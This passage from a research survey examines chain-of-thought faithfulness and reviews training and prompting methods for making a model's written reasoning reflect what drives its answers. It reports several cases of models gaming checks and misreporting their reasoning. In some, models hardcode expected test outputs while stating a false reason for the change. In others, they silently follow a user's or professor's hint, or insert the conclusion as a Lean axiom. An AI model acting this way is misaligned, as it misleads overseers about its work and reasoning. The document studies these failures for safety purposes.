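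| Bias | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Answer is A in every example | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the user's suggestion. Subquestions answered in one context did worse than an ordinary chain of thought, and both did worse than the same model answering without written reasoning, which lost 16.6 points. The researchers had thought this format might resist the suggestion, because a slanted set of questions and answers seemed harder to write than a slanted argument. Only answering the subquestions in separate contexts helped, so isolation appears to matter more than format for hidden influences.

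Answering each subquestion in isolation reduces the influence of the user's opinion on the model's answer, but doesn't make the model report that influence. An explanation that doesn't mention the opinion therefore leaves out less. Some influence remains, probably because the model still reads the full question when it chooses the subquestions and combines the answers.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts also blocks information whether or not the model should use it. In another test, users introduced themselves and their views before asking a question on a related topic. A model that ignored those views should disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of its answers with a chain of thought and in 14.7% with separate contexts. The researchers do not count this increase as better faithfulness. With a chain of thought, the model reasoned openly about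 what the user would like to hear, while with separate contexts it probably just left the user's views out of its subquestions.

The same difficulty helps explain the lower accuracy. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated the subquestion in much the same form. At other times, the answers supported more than one option and the model picked one without giving a reason, which left a gap at the last step.

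### The valve that no subquestion asks about

Suppose the factory manager's model answers each subquestion in a separate context. It reads the incident file and writes three subquestions. What happens to maintenance when a plant cuts its budget? Can poor maintenance make a tank leak? What should staff do when a tank leaks? The answers are sensible: repairs get postponed, poor maintenance can cause a leak, and staff should leave. The model combines them into the same sentence about the badly maintained plant, which still leaves out the valve and the pressure.

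Answering each subquestion in a fresh context may even make this omission more likely. A model that answers "Why did the tank leak?" in one continuous text can look back at the incident file and find the valve. In a fresh context, it can find the valve only if the subquestion quotes the relevant passage, and the model would quote that passage only if it had already identified the valve as important.

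The model can still add a step that its first list missed, because it revises the list after each round. If one answer states that poor maintenance alone does not make a tank leak and that some part has to fail, the model could add a subquestion about which part failed, but only if it detects the gap.

A person could also fix the questions in advance. Starting from the evacuation, the prompt could ask which event directly caused it, then what caused that event, and so on back to the budget. This would make it much harder for the model to skip the valve, but each context would need the whole file, including any note in which an inspector blames the budget cut, so the protection against hidden influences would be weaker. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured accuracy and faithfulness rather than coverage of the story, so their experiment can't show how often the subquestions miss a causal step.

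### Newer models

The 2023 experiment used one model, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues caution that other models may benefit more or less. Nobody appears to have repeated the truncation and inserted-error tests on a reasoning model that answers subquestions separately. Separate answering might be less effective with such a model, since it could work out an answer to the whole question while planning and then choose subquestions that lead to that answer.

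Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, where they rebuilt factored decomposition for three small open models. They do not say whether the models' built-in reasoning was switched on. They used 100 questions from a benchmark designed to elicit social bias. In one, two women sit on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and the model has to answer which of them knew her material.

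The main score is the correlation that Matton and colleagues introduced, which compares how much each factor affects the answer with how often the explanations cite it:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to cite exactly what influenced it | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

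The models scored higher with separate contexts than with an ordinary prompt every time, but the gains are small compared with the uncertainty. Gemma's plausible range is 0.38 to 0.83 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 to 0.91 with separate contexts. A second measure was how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer to a changed question. On this measure, both Qwen models improved slightly and Gemma got worse.

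Luo and colleagues also counted hidden factors, which affect the answer much more than the explanations indicate. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-27B had 12, and separate contexts did not reduce the number. This is disappointing, because the prompt told the model to leave unnecessary background out of its subquestions. In the worked examples, "Person 1 is a woman" and "Person 2 is 71 years old" never reach the context where the subquestions are answered, but the model still reads those details when it writes its subquestions.

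In their own method, the model first answers and explains as usual. A second model lists the factors in the question that the explanation did not credit and deletes them. The first model then answers the shortened question in a fresh context, so the deleted factors can't influence the new answer. This cut the number of hidden factors from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 for Gemma. It did not help Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations credited different factors from one attempt to the next. Adding separate contexts to the method reduced that model's count from 15 to 6.

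Deletion makes sense for bias, because a candidate's gender should not decide who gets a nursing job, but it would do harm in the factory example. If the first explanation mentions only the budget, the leak and the evacuation, the second model would delete the valve and the pressure from the incident file. The new explanation might then cover all of the model's reasoning, but it could not cover the accident. Luo and colleagues justify deletion on the grounds that hidden factors are often irrelevant, but the valve is relevant to the accident.

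*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about the drawbacks of decomposition for stronger models. The researchers tested nine models on 1,433 questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They checked every list of subquestions by hand, so bad subquestions could not be the reason for a wrong answer.

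Llama 3.3 70B did better on all six sets of questions when it answered each subquestion in isolation, by 1.5 to 22.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1, which reasons before it answers, did worse on five of the six, by 3.0 to 7.8 points. When it received all the subquestions at once, its accuracy stayed within about three points of its direct answers. Apparently, a stronger model needs subquestions less and loses accuracy when it answers them in isolation.

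Madhwal and colleagues did not test faithfulness, but they observed that a model sometimes answered the full question correctly and then failed to supply the intermediate facts when asked for them one by one. They suspect that the direct answer came from a shortcut. If so, a correct list of subquestions and answers would justify the answer without showing how the model first reached it.

### Handing the steps to a program

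In all these methods, a language model still gives the final answer, which may not depend on the steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* groups the method of answering subproblems separately with another that prevents this. In that method, the model writes its steps in a formal language, and an ordinary computer program runs them to produce the answer.

The answer then becomes, in the terms of *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), an execution of what the model wrote.

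Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided the work into two stages. In the first, a language model translates the question into a chain that alternates between subproblems in English and code that solves them. The authors' DebugML page lists Python among the languages they used, along with Datalog, for logical rules, and PDDL, for planning. In the second stage, a solver runs the code and returns the answer. For the triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12, the code could be:

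$$c = \sqrt{5^2 + 12^2}, \qquad \text{perimeter} = 5 + 12 + c$$

The solver gets 30 only by following these two lines. Without the first line, the second cannot run, because $c$ has no value. The solving stage is therefore faithful by construction, which no prompt can achieve for a chain of thought in plain English.

The guarantee does not cover the model's translation of the problem into a program. A model that has already worked out the answer without showing its steps could write "perimeter = 30", and the solver would run that too. Luo and colleagues point out that a hidden factor can also influence which program the model writes. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes an early system of this type for logic problems, states that the system's reasoning is faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly.

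In the factory example, the model could write rules such as "if the valve sticks, pressure builds" and "if pressure builds, the tank leaks", and have the solver derive the evacuation from the budget cut. If the model omitted a rule, the derivation would fail and expose the gap, which is an advantage over prose. But the model could also write the single rule "if the budget is cut, the tank leaks", and the derivation would succeed without the valve. The solver can't detect that such a rule skips steps.

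Newer systems mostly try to make the translation more robust. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model builds a graph of the problem's logic, then turns it into code. If the code fails, the model tries again using the error messages. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) allows for translation errors by relaxing the logic and searching for the points where the chain breaks. Both should help when code fails or a chain doesn't connect. The coarse rule about the budget causes neither problem, so both systems would probably miss it.

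Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, checks that a proof follows from its axioms, the statements it takes as given, but not that the axioms match the English problem they were translated from. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) examined whether models exploit this weakness. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems from English into Lean and then tried to prove or refute each problem's conclusion.

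Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic cheating when the models translated and proved in one go. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the translation as faithful in 95 of 124 proofs that reached a wrong answer. It missed some bad translations, so the true number may be lower.

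Kim and colleagues then separated the two tasks. The model first wrote the axioms, then had to prove the conclusion in a second stage without changing them. A similar separation helped Radhakrishnan and colleagues, but here it mainly changed where the errors occurred. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts despite the instruction, and in 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals such additions. The design may have encouraged some of these additions, because a model that found its axioms inadequate in the second stage could not go back and revise them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, and its errors were already present in the translation.

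In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that the country with the most medals at the place where the games took place also won the most at those games. The problem never states this rule because it is so obvious. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it reported its answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it stated the conclusion, so the proof no longer needed the missing rule. The proof passed Lean's check, and the judge did not notice the change.

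## Training the answer to depend on the written steps

A solver computes its answer only from the program, whereas a model that reasons in plain English can still read the question when it answers, so it can bypass its written steps. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't prevent this. Since 2024, several groups have changed the training so that the answer has to come from the steps, and one of them has also restricted what the model can read while it answers.

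### Two paths to the answer

A question can influence an answer along two paths:

$$\text{question} \rightarrow \text{steps} \rightarrow \text{answer} \qquad\qquad \text{question} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

Zaman and Srivastava's comparison of direct and indirect effects works for whole questions as well as for hints. Replacing only the steps with steps written for a different question gives the *indirect effect*, and replacing only the question gives the *direct effect*.

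Suppose a model reads a factory's incident file, writes its reasoning and judges whether a tank is safe to restart. In a second version of the file, the valve works.

| File the model reads | Steps it is given | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | Written for the stuck valve | 90% |
| Working valve | Written for the stuck valve | 80% |
| Stuck valve | Written for the working valve | 30% |

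The direct effect is 90 − 80 = 10 points and the indirect effect is 90 − 30 = 60 points, so this model relies mostly on its text. If the 80% and 30% were swapped, it would be answering mostly from the file.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West et al., 2024) estimated both effects for twelve models by measuring how far accuracy fell after each swap. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered steps. On school mathematics problems, it often treated those steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. These corrections lowered its indirect effect but reveal little about whether it uses its own steps when they are unaltered.

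### FRODO: one model writes and another answers

Paul and colleagues then built FRODO, which divides the work between two small models. They took the training rationales from GPT-3.5, using only the questions it had answered correctly. They also had a language model write counterfactual rationales, which argue for a different answer.

1. The writing model first learns to reproduce the correct rationales by supervised fine-tuning. A second round of training, called direct preference optimization, shows it pairs of rationales and makes the correct one more likely relative to a counterfactual or irrelevant one.
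2. The answering model receives the question and a rationale. It learns to give the correct answer after the correct rationale and the counterfactual answer after the counterfactual one.
3. A further term in the answering model's loss widens the gap between how strongly it favours the correct answer after each of the two rationales.

The second stage works against the shortcut by giving the same question two different target answers, so a model that ignores the rationale can't get both right.

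The baseline also used one model to write and another to answer, but trained both with the ordinary token-level loss. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and QuaRel, which has questions about how one quantity affects another:

| Training | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA indirect effect | QuaRel accuracy | QuaRel indirect effect |
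|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on rationales | 65.1% | 32.2 | 84.2% | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 82.1% | 39.9 | 93.5% | 31.2 |

FRODO did not reduce accuracy here, but its higher accuracy makes the gain in faithfulness harder to interpret. The indirect effect is a fall in accuracy, so it can be larger for a model that gets more questions right. Divided by accuracy, the indirect effect on StrategyQA is about 49% for both kinds of training, and on QuaRel it is 35% for the baseline and 33% for FRODO. These ratios are rough because the accuracies come from each model's own rationales and the indirect effects from rationales by GPT-4. Even so, much of the apparent gain in dependence may just reflect better answers.

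The indirect effect is also close to what FRODO trains for, since both involve the answer changing when the rationale changes. Paul and colleagues did examine the rationales directly, reading 100 from before and after the preference training. The share that was relevant to the question rose from 74% to 77% on QuaRel and from 54% to 59% on a set of science questions. Missing content was still the most common fault after training, as 56% of the remaining errors were rationales without enough information to support a correct answer.

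### LIFT: learning to follow a changed step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, train a single model, using altered versions of its own reasoning:

1. The model answers a question with written steps.
2. Software replaces one step with an unrelated fact from a similar domain, such as a different equation, and the model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step.
3. The model continues from the altered step to a new ending.
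4. The researchers score the alteration by how much less likely the original answer has become.

With $a$ as the original answer, $q$ as the question, $r$ as the original steps and $r'$ as the altered ones, the score is

$$s = \ln p(a \mid q, r) - \ln p(a \mid q, r')$$

A score of 2 means the original answer became about seven times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues keep the altered texts that score between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the model has usually ignored or corrected the false step, and above 8, the text tends to be incoherent. They then fine-tune the model on what comes after the altered step, giving more weight to texts with higher scores. The altered step has no weight, so the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

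To protect accuracy, they attach the correct answer to the higher-scoring texts. This works against the method's aim by training the model to give the right answer even after a false step has disrupted the reasoning. The conflict appears in their results on GSM8K, the primary-school word problems. Qwen3-8B averaged a score of 3.14 when trained without the correct answers, but solved only 39% of the problems. When trained with them, it averaged 1.33 and solved 87%.

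The next table compares LIFT with its baseline:

| Model and questions | Score, baseline | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but the fall from 50% to 41% is larger than their margins of error. The baseline is a bigger problem for judging token-level supervision, because the baseline models were trained only on final answers, which nobody would expect to make answers depend more on the written steps. The comparison shows that LIFT increases this dependence more than answer-only training does, but not whether LIFT beats fine-tuning on rationales.

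LIFT uses the score in the table to select and weight its training texts. Two measures it did not train on also rose for all three models. One replaces a step and leaves the later steps alone, and the other cuts the text off partway. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the loss of confidence from cutting the text rose from 3.47 to 4.66, so the change isn't specific to the planted facts.

A higher score is not always an improvement. In the published example, the question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore at a funeral, and the prompt includes the facts that happy hardcore is a kind of dance music, raves are energetic and funerals are sombre. Before LIFT, Qwen3-4B wrote four sensible steps, and replacing any of them had no effect on its confidence. After LIFT, it wrote three steps with much the same content, and each replacement made the right answer about 20 times less likely. But the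 prompt still contained all the facts needed to answer, so a person who found a stray remark in their notes would reread the question and answer correctly. The original model may have done the equivalent.

### CASE: hiding the question from the answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine special training data with a restriction on what the model can read. They fine-tune one model on four sets of examples:

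- The ordinary set has a question, correct steps and the correct answer. The model learns to write both the steps and the answer.
- The counterfactual set keeps the question but has steps that lead to a wrong answer, and the model learns to give that answer.
- The biased set adds a sentence to the question, "An MIT professor believes the answer is", followed by a wrong option. The steps are correct, and so is the answer the model learns to give.
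- The empty set removes the question and keeps the correct steps and answer.

In the last three sets, only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the model does not learn to write bad reasoning. In use, the model reads the question and writes its steps as usual, but a mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question's tokens. On multiple-choice questions, the answer options stay visible.

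Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their comparison includes an earlier method that they treat as standard supervised fine-tuning, which uses the ordinary loss on rationales meant to be faithful. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed when dots replace the steps | Answers changed when the question is swapped |
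|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 86.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 88.2% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| FRODO | 81.4% | 48.0% | 8.6% |
| CASE, training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| CASE, mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 2.8% |
| CASE, both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 0.8% |

The last column shows the direct effect, where lower is better. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy by two points but barely changed how much the model depended on its steps. CASE's training data reduced the direct effect, but most of the reduction came from the mask, which lowered it even in a model with no fine-tuning. Over all twelve combinations of model and question set, CASE was about as accurate as standard fine-tuning, averaging 74.9% compared with 74.5%.

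The mask nearly guarantees a gain of this size. A model that can see neither the question nor any real steps has little information besides the answer options, so its answer is bound to change often. Swapping the question should have little effect, because the answer's tokens can't read it. These two columns mainly confirm that the mask works. Accuracy also held up, which is more informative because it means the steps usually contained enough information to pick the right option.

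CASE's training data had its largest effect on a different test, in which counterfactual steps replace the model's own. With Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, the answer changed in 59% of cases after standard fine-tuning, 99% after CASE's training without the mask, and 83% with the mask added. But Wang and colleagues generated the steps for this test with the same prompt as the counterfactual training set, so the model may have learned to follow that particular style of reasoning.

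Their comparison also retests FRODO, which competes with their own method. FRODO made Llama 3.1 8B's answers depend much more on the written steps, but this advantage did not carry over to Qwen3-8B. On the same science questions, replacing the steps with dots changed 7% of Qwen3-8B's answers with FRODO and 22% with standard fine-tuning.

Information about the question can also reach the answer without appearing in the written steps. The mask hides the question's tokens from the answer, but the answer can still draw on the activations at each word of the steps, which the model computed while it could see the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their results suggests that it happens. When they masked the whole question on StrategyQA, swapping it still changed 65% of answers, even though the written steps stayed the same. Two random guesses at a yes-or-no question would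 differ only half the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the figure. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of giving a true-or-false verdict on a hidden statement. That difficulty and the information passing through the activations may both contribute. After trying different proportions, Wang and colleagues settled on masking 80% of the question for this task, which left the direct effect at 48%, compared with 25% for standard fine-tuning.

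If the question is deleted before the model answers, the answer should depend only on the written steps. When Wang and colleagues tried this on an easier set of science questions, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%. Yet swapping the question still appeared to change 20% of the answers, though it should have no effect on a model that can't see the question. Some of these changes must have another cause, perhaps randomness in how the model generates words.

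### Changing what reinforcement learning reinforces

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* starts from three requirements for a chain of thought $C$ that stands between a prompt $P$ and an answer $A$:

- *Sufficiency* means that the steps determine the answer. The remaining uncertainty, $H(A \mid C)$, is low.
- *Completeness*, as defined earlier, means that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the steps are known, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
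- *Necessity* means that changing the steps changes the answer.

The researchers point out that steps can be necessary for the answer and still omit important information from the prompt. If a model calculates one half of a problem and takes the other half from a professor's hint, changing the written calculation will change the answer, even though the steps leave out the hint.

One of their own checks supports this. They compared two models in cases where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54%. Yet Qwen3-8B appeared to depend less on its text according to a measure of necessity, which is based on how much the answer's probabilities shift when the model can't read its steps. Anyone using that measure to choose the more open model would have chosen the wrong one. The researchers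 attribute the mismatch to a flaw in the measure, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

These training methods change how the model learns from its responses and rewards during reinforcement learning, but not the responses or rewards themselves. One method masks the prompt from the answer when calculating the update. Another leaves the calculation unchanged and blocks only the learning signal that runs directly from the answer to the prompt. A third disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it directly helps less. The most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.

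The researchers compared these methods with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, and it rarely mentioned doing so. With all four new methods, the model mentioned it much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

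The second task was to repair faulty code, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. With the smaller model, nearly all the code passed the visible tests but only about 32% passed hidden ones. The models almost never mentioned the table in their chain of thought after ordinary training, but did so in most cases after CoT Gradient. They still cheated after CoT Gradient.

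In the third experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems without hints, then tested on problems with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and the model followed the hints about as often, but its chains of thought were still more transparent about them.

These results come closer to measuring omissions than the scores for FRODO, LIFT and CASE, because the researchers knew which factor should appear in the text and checked whether it did. However, they defined a mention broadly. In the arithmetic task, a chain of thought counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, so a model that followed the hint and wrote its final result there would pass even if it never referred to the professor. In the mathematics task, the researchers also counted explicit references to the hint. These became rarer during ordinary training but held steady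 with CoT Gradient, so the method did help, but less than the broad measure suggests.

The published code example has a similar weakness. After training with CoT Gradient, the model writes in its reasoning that the faulty program does not handle an empty list and that a corrected version will follow, then writes out the table of expected outputs. A programmer who reads as far as the table will discover the cheating, but the sentences before it give a false reason for the change.

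All this evidence concerns reinforcement learning. The researchers did not test their methods against supervised fine-tuning on rationales, so their gains can't be compared with those of FRODO or CASE.

### A small addition to fine-tuning on correct answers

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* modifies rejection sampling, a common form of fine-tuning in which a model trains on those of its own responses with correct answers. For each step in a response, a second language model lists the earlier steps needed to justify it. In an account of the factory accident, the step "pressure built" would need "the valve stuck" but not "the staff evacuated last year too".

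The new version adds a term to the ordinary training objective that uses only the supporting steps:

$$(1-\alpha)\ln p(\text{step} \mid \text{question, all earlier steps}) + \alpha \ln p(\text{step} \mid \text{question, supporting steps})$$

The final answer counts as one of the steps. The researchers measure unfaithfulness as the percentage of the model's dependence on its earlier text that goes beyond the supporting steps. For Qwen3-4B on a set of competition mathematics problems, with $\alpha$ at 0.001, the results were as follows (the margins are standard errors):

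| Training | Unfaithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26 ± 0.59 | 75.7% |
| Standard | 19.77 ± 0.65 | 78.2% |
| With the added term | 19.66 ± 0.63 | 78.5% |
| With the added term, unneeded steps removed | 18.25 ± 0.61 | 78.8% |

Standard training made the model more accurate but less faithful by this measure. The added term improved faithfulness by 0.11 points, far less than the standard error. Its gains for Qwen3-30B on the same problems (0.45 points) and for a small Mistral model on questions that combine several facts (0.29 points) were also within the standard error. The researchers call the improvement relatively modest, which overstates the result because all three gains could be due to chance.

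The last row did better, with half the value of $\alpha$. For that row, the researchers first deleted every step that did not lead to the answer, which probably accounts for most of the difference. Such deletions could make explanations of events worse. For example, an explanation might rule out a rusted tank wall before turning to the valve. No later step depends on the sentence about rust, so it might be deleted, even though a reader who suspected rust would need it.

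The added term also does little to prevent the shortcut. Both of its parts include the question, so a model that answers straight from the question can score perfectly. The list of supporting steps covers only what the response contains, so it can't include a valve that the model never mentions.

### Why a necessary text can still be incomplete

Among these comparisons, the one in *CASE* is the strongest evidence against relying on token-level supervision. Fine-tuning on rationales barely changed how much the answers depended on the text, while blocking the path from the question changed it a great deal. However, an answer's dependence on its explanation does not show that the explanation is complete.

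Suppose the factory manager asks whether keeping the old budget would have prevented the accident. The model writes "The budget cut caused the tank to leak" and answers yes from that sentence alone. If a researcher replaces the sentence with one saying that lightning caused the leak, the answer becomes no. The indirect effect is as large as it can be and the direct effect is zero. The text omits the valve and the pressure between E1 and E4, yet it meets the definition of completeness in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, because nothing else in the incident file would help anyone predict the answer.

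The written steps may also be an incomplete account of the model's own reasoning. All these tests examine how the answer depends on the steps, but the model must first derive the steps from the file. It might use the valve to infer the leak within a single forward pass, then write only the leak. No mask on the answer would reveal that, or the influence of the hints that Zaman and Srivastava found changing the reasoning without appearing in it. None of the methods here prevents the model from leaving such influences out of its steps.

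*CASE* includes two explanations of the same question that show dependence and coverage don't always occur together. The question asks what students can most likely determine just by looking at two fossils from different rock layers. The options include the fossils' exact age and the correct answer, the type of environment in which the organisms lived. A model trained with another method, FoCus, wrote that students could work out the relative age but not the exact one, then chose the exact age, so it didn't use the decisive step it had written. The model trained with CASE wrote that students could infer the likely time period and environment, and chose the environment. Its answer follows from its text, but the text doesn't explain why the exact age is wrong.

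In the extreme case, a model trained to make its answer depend on its written steps could write only the answer and then copy it. Wang and colleagues say that forcing the text alone to determine the answer from the start could produce rationales that simply reveal the answer. This is one reason they keep ordinary training on full rationales alongside their other examples.

Both the question and the training therefore affect what the model has to write. If the manager asked which part to replace and a mask hid the file, the text would have to mention the valve. But "The valve needs replacing" would be enough, and the pressure would still be missing.

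## Training explanations to predict what the model will do

An explanation can be very short if it only has to determine one answer, but it must contain more if readers also need to predict how the model would answer a related question. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets readers make that prediction, and several groups have recently used it as a training signal.

### Changing the file

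Suppose a model reads an incident file that stops before the tank leaks and predicts that the staff will have to evacuate. It might explain the prediction in either of these ways:

- A: "The budget cut left the plant badly maintained, so an evacuation is likely."
- B: "The valve has stuck, so pressure will build until the tank leaks."

A researcher edits the file so that the valve works and asks an observer what the model will now predict. An observer who has read explanation A will expect the model to predict an evacuation again, because the budget cut is still in the file, while one who has read explanation B will expect it to predict none. The researcher then runs the model on the edited file and rewards the explanation if the observer was right.

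If the model no longer predicts an evacuation, B gets the reward. If it still predicts one because it relies only on the budget, A gets the reward, even though B explains the accident better. The reward therefore favours explanations that cover the model's reasoning, so training adds the valve to the explanation only if the model uses it.

The reward also encourages an explanation to include a step only if some edited file tests that step. For example, "The valve has stuck" is enough to predict what the model will do when the file is edited so that the valve works. To reward mentioning the pressure as well, the researcher needs another file in which the valve sticks but a relief vent keeps the pressure down.

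Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard training has trouble specifying properties like this because it scores each response on its own. "I would have predicted no evacuation if the valve had worked" may be a perfectly good sentence, but only the model's answer to a different file makes it true or false. They propose scoring related responses together:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

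Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related inputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's responses, and $\phi$ is higher when the responses fit each other. The proposal is to combine this with an ordinary objective to rule out trivial solutions, such as a model that predicts an evacuation for every file, which would be very easy to predict.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this idea to reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method repeats most of the following steps for up to six rounds:

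1. The researchers make pairs of questions. In the cue version, one question contains a cue such as a professor's opinion and the other is the same question without it. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least instead of the most.
2. The model answers both questions.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
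4. The model rewrites its own unfaithful reasoning. In the cue version, it adds an explicit statement that the cue influenced it. It has ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss for one question is

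$$L = -R\ln p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\,R\ln\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where $r^+$ and $y^+$ are faithful reasoning and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are the unfaithful pair. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the second grows as the unfaithful text becomes more likely. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone.

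In the cue version, the simulator has to detect whether the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts score it by the geometric mean of two rates, which are the share of changed answers it correctly labels as changed and the share of other answers it correctly labels as unchanged. A model that attributed every answer to a cue would score zero, because the simulator would not label any of the unchanged answers correctly.

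Hase and Potts report an improvement of 35 points on questions with cues and 2 points on general questions. Across four sets of questions with cues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained 31 to 48 points. On a set about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator's catch rate rose from 12% to 87%, while its false alarm rate stayed below 3%. The model's own accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

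In one example, a user describes eating a doughnut that her husband was saving, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but it called the act inconsiderate and wrote that it would have answered yes without her opinion and was changing its answer to match her view.

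Prompting was much less effective than training. Hase and Potts tried prompts that asked a large Qwen model for an exhaustive account of its reasoning, gave it Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and described the simulation test to it. Training beat the best of these prompts by 25 points. When they set gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer, its reasoning did not become reliably more informative about cues.

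Rewriting, which supplies the missing sentence directly, also worked better than reinforcement learning, which relies on the model producing that sentence by chance. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a score of 78 in two hours, while reinforcement learning on the same reward took more than ten. On cues that were not in the training data, the model scored 81 with rewriting, while reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67. The reasoning went from 137 words to about 133 with rewriting, and to 187 with reinforcement learning.

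The method largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect. The score for these cues rose from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly. This matters for causal explanations because investigators often reach a cause by ruling out others. If an inspection report steers a model away from blaming a rusted tank wall, the model may still not mention the report after this kind of training.

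### What the gap between 35 and 2 means

The two gains are on different scales, so they can't be compared by dividing 35 by 2. Most cues have no effect on the answer, and Hase and Potts say that about 80% of the reasoning in the cue version may already count as faithful before training. The simulator could therefore have gained at most about 20 points in plain accuracy. The general version is measured by plain accuracy and starts at around 75%, so the simulator could have gained at most about 25 points.

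Part of the small gain did not come from better reasoning. Hase and Potts also had the simulator predict from the model's answer alone, to measure how much the reasoning adds. On two of the four sets of questions, the advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict, and the reasoning contributed nothing to the improvement. On a fifth set, a broad test of general knowledge, there was no improvement.

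The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers know what is missing in the cue version and can add it in one sentence. Rewriting succeeded nearly every time with cues, but for at most 70 to 80% of the general questions, even after ten attempts. A missing reasoning step resembles the general case, because nobody knows in advance which step is missing. A model can learn to write "I am deferring to the user's opinion" without learning to check its reasoning for gaps, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two versions of their training.

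The two points are weaker evidence about how many steps the reasoning leaves out. One of the related questions is about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The model may answer it using facts about gases that it didn't use in its first answer, so even a complete account of that first answer might not help the simulator.

### Teaching a model to admit an influence

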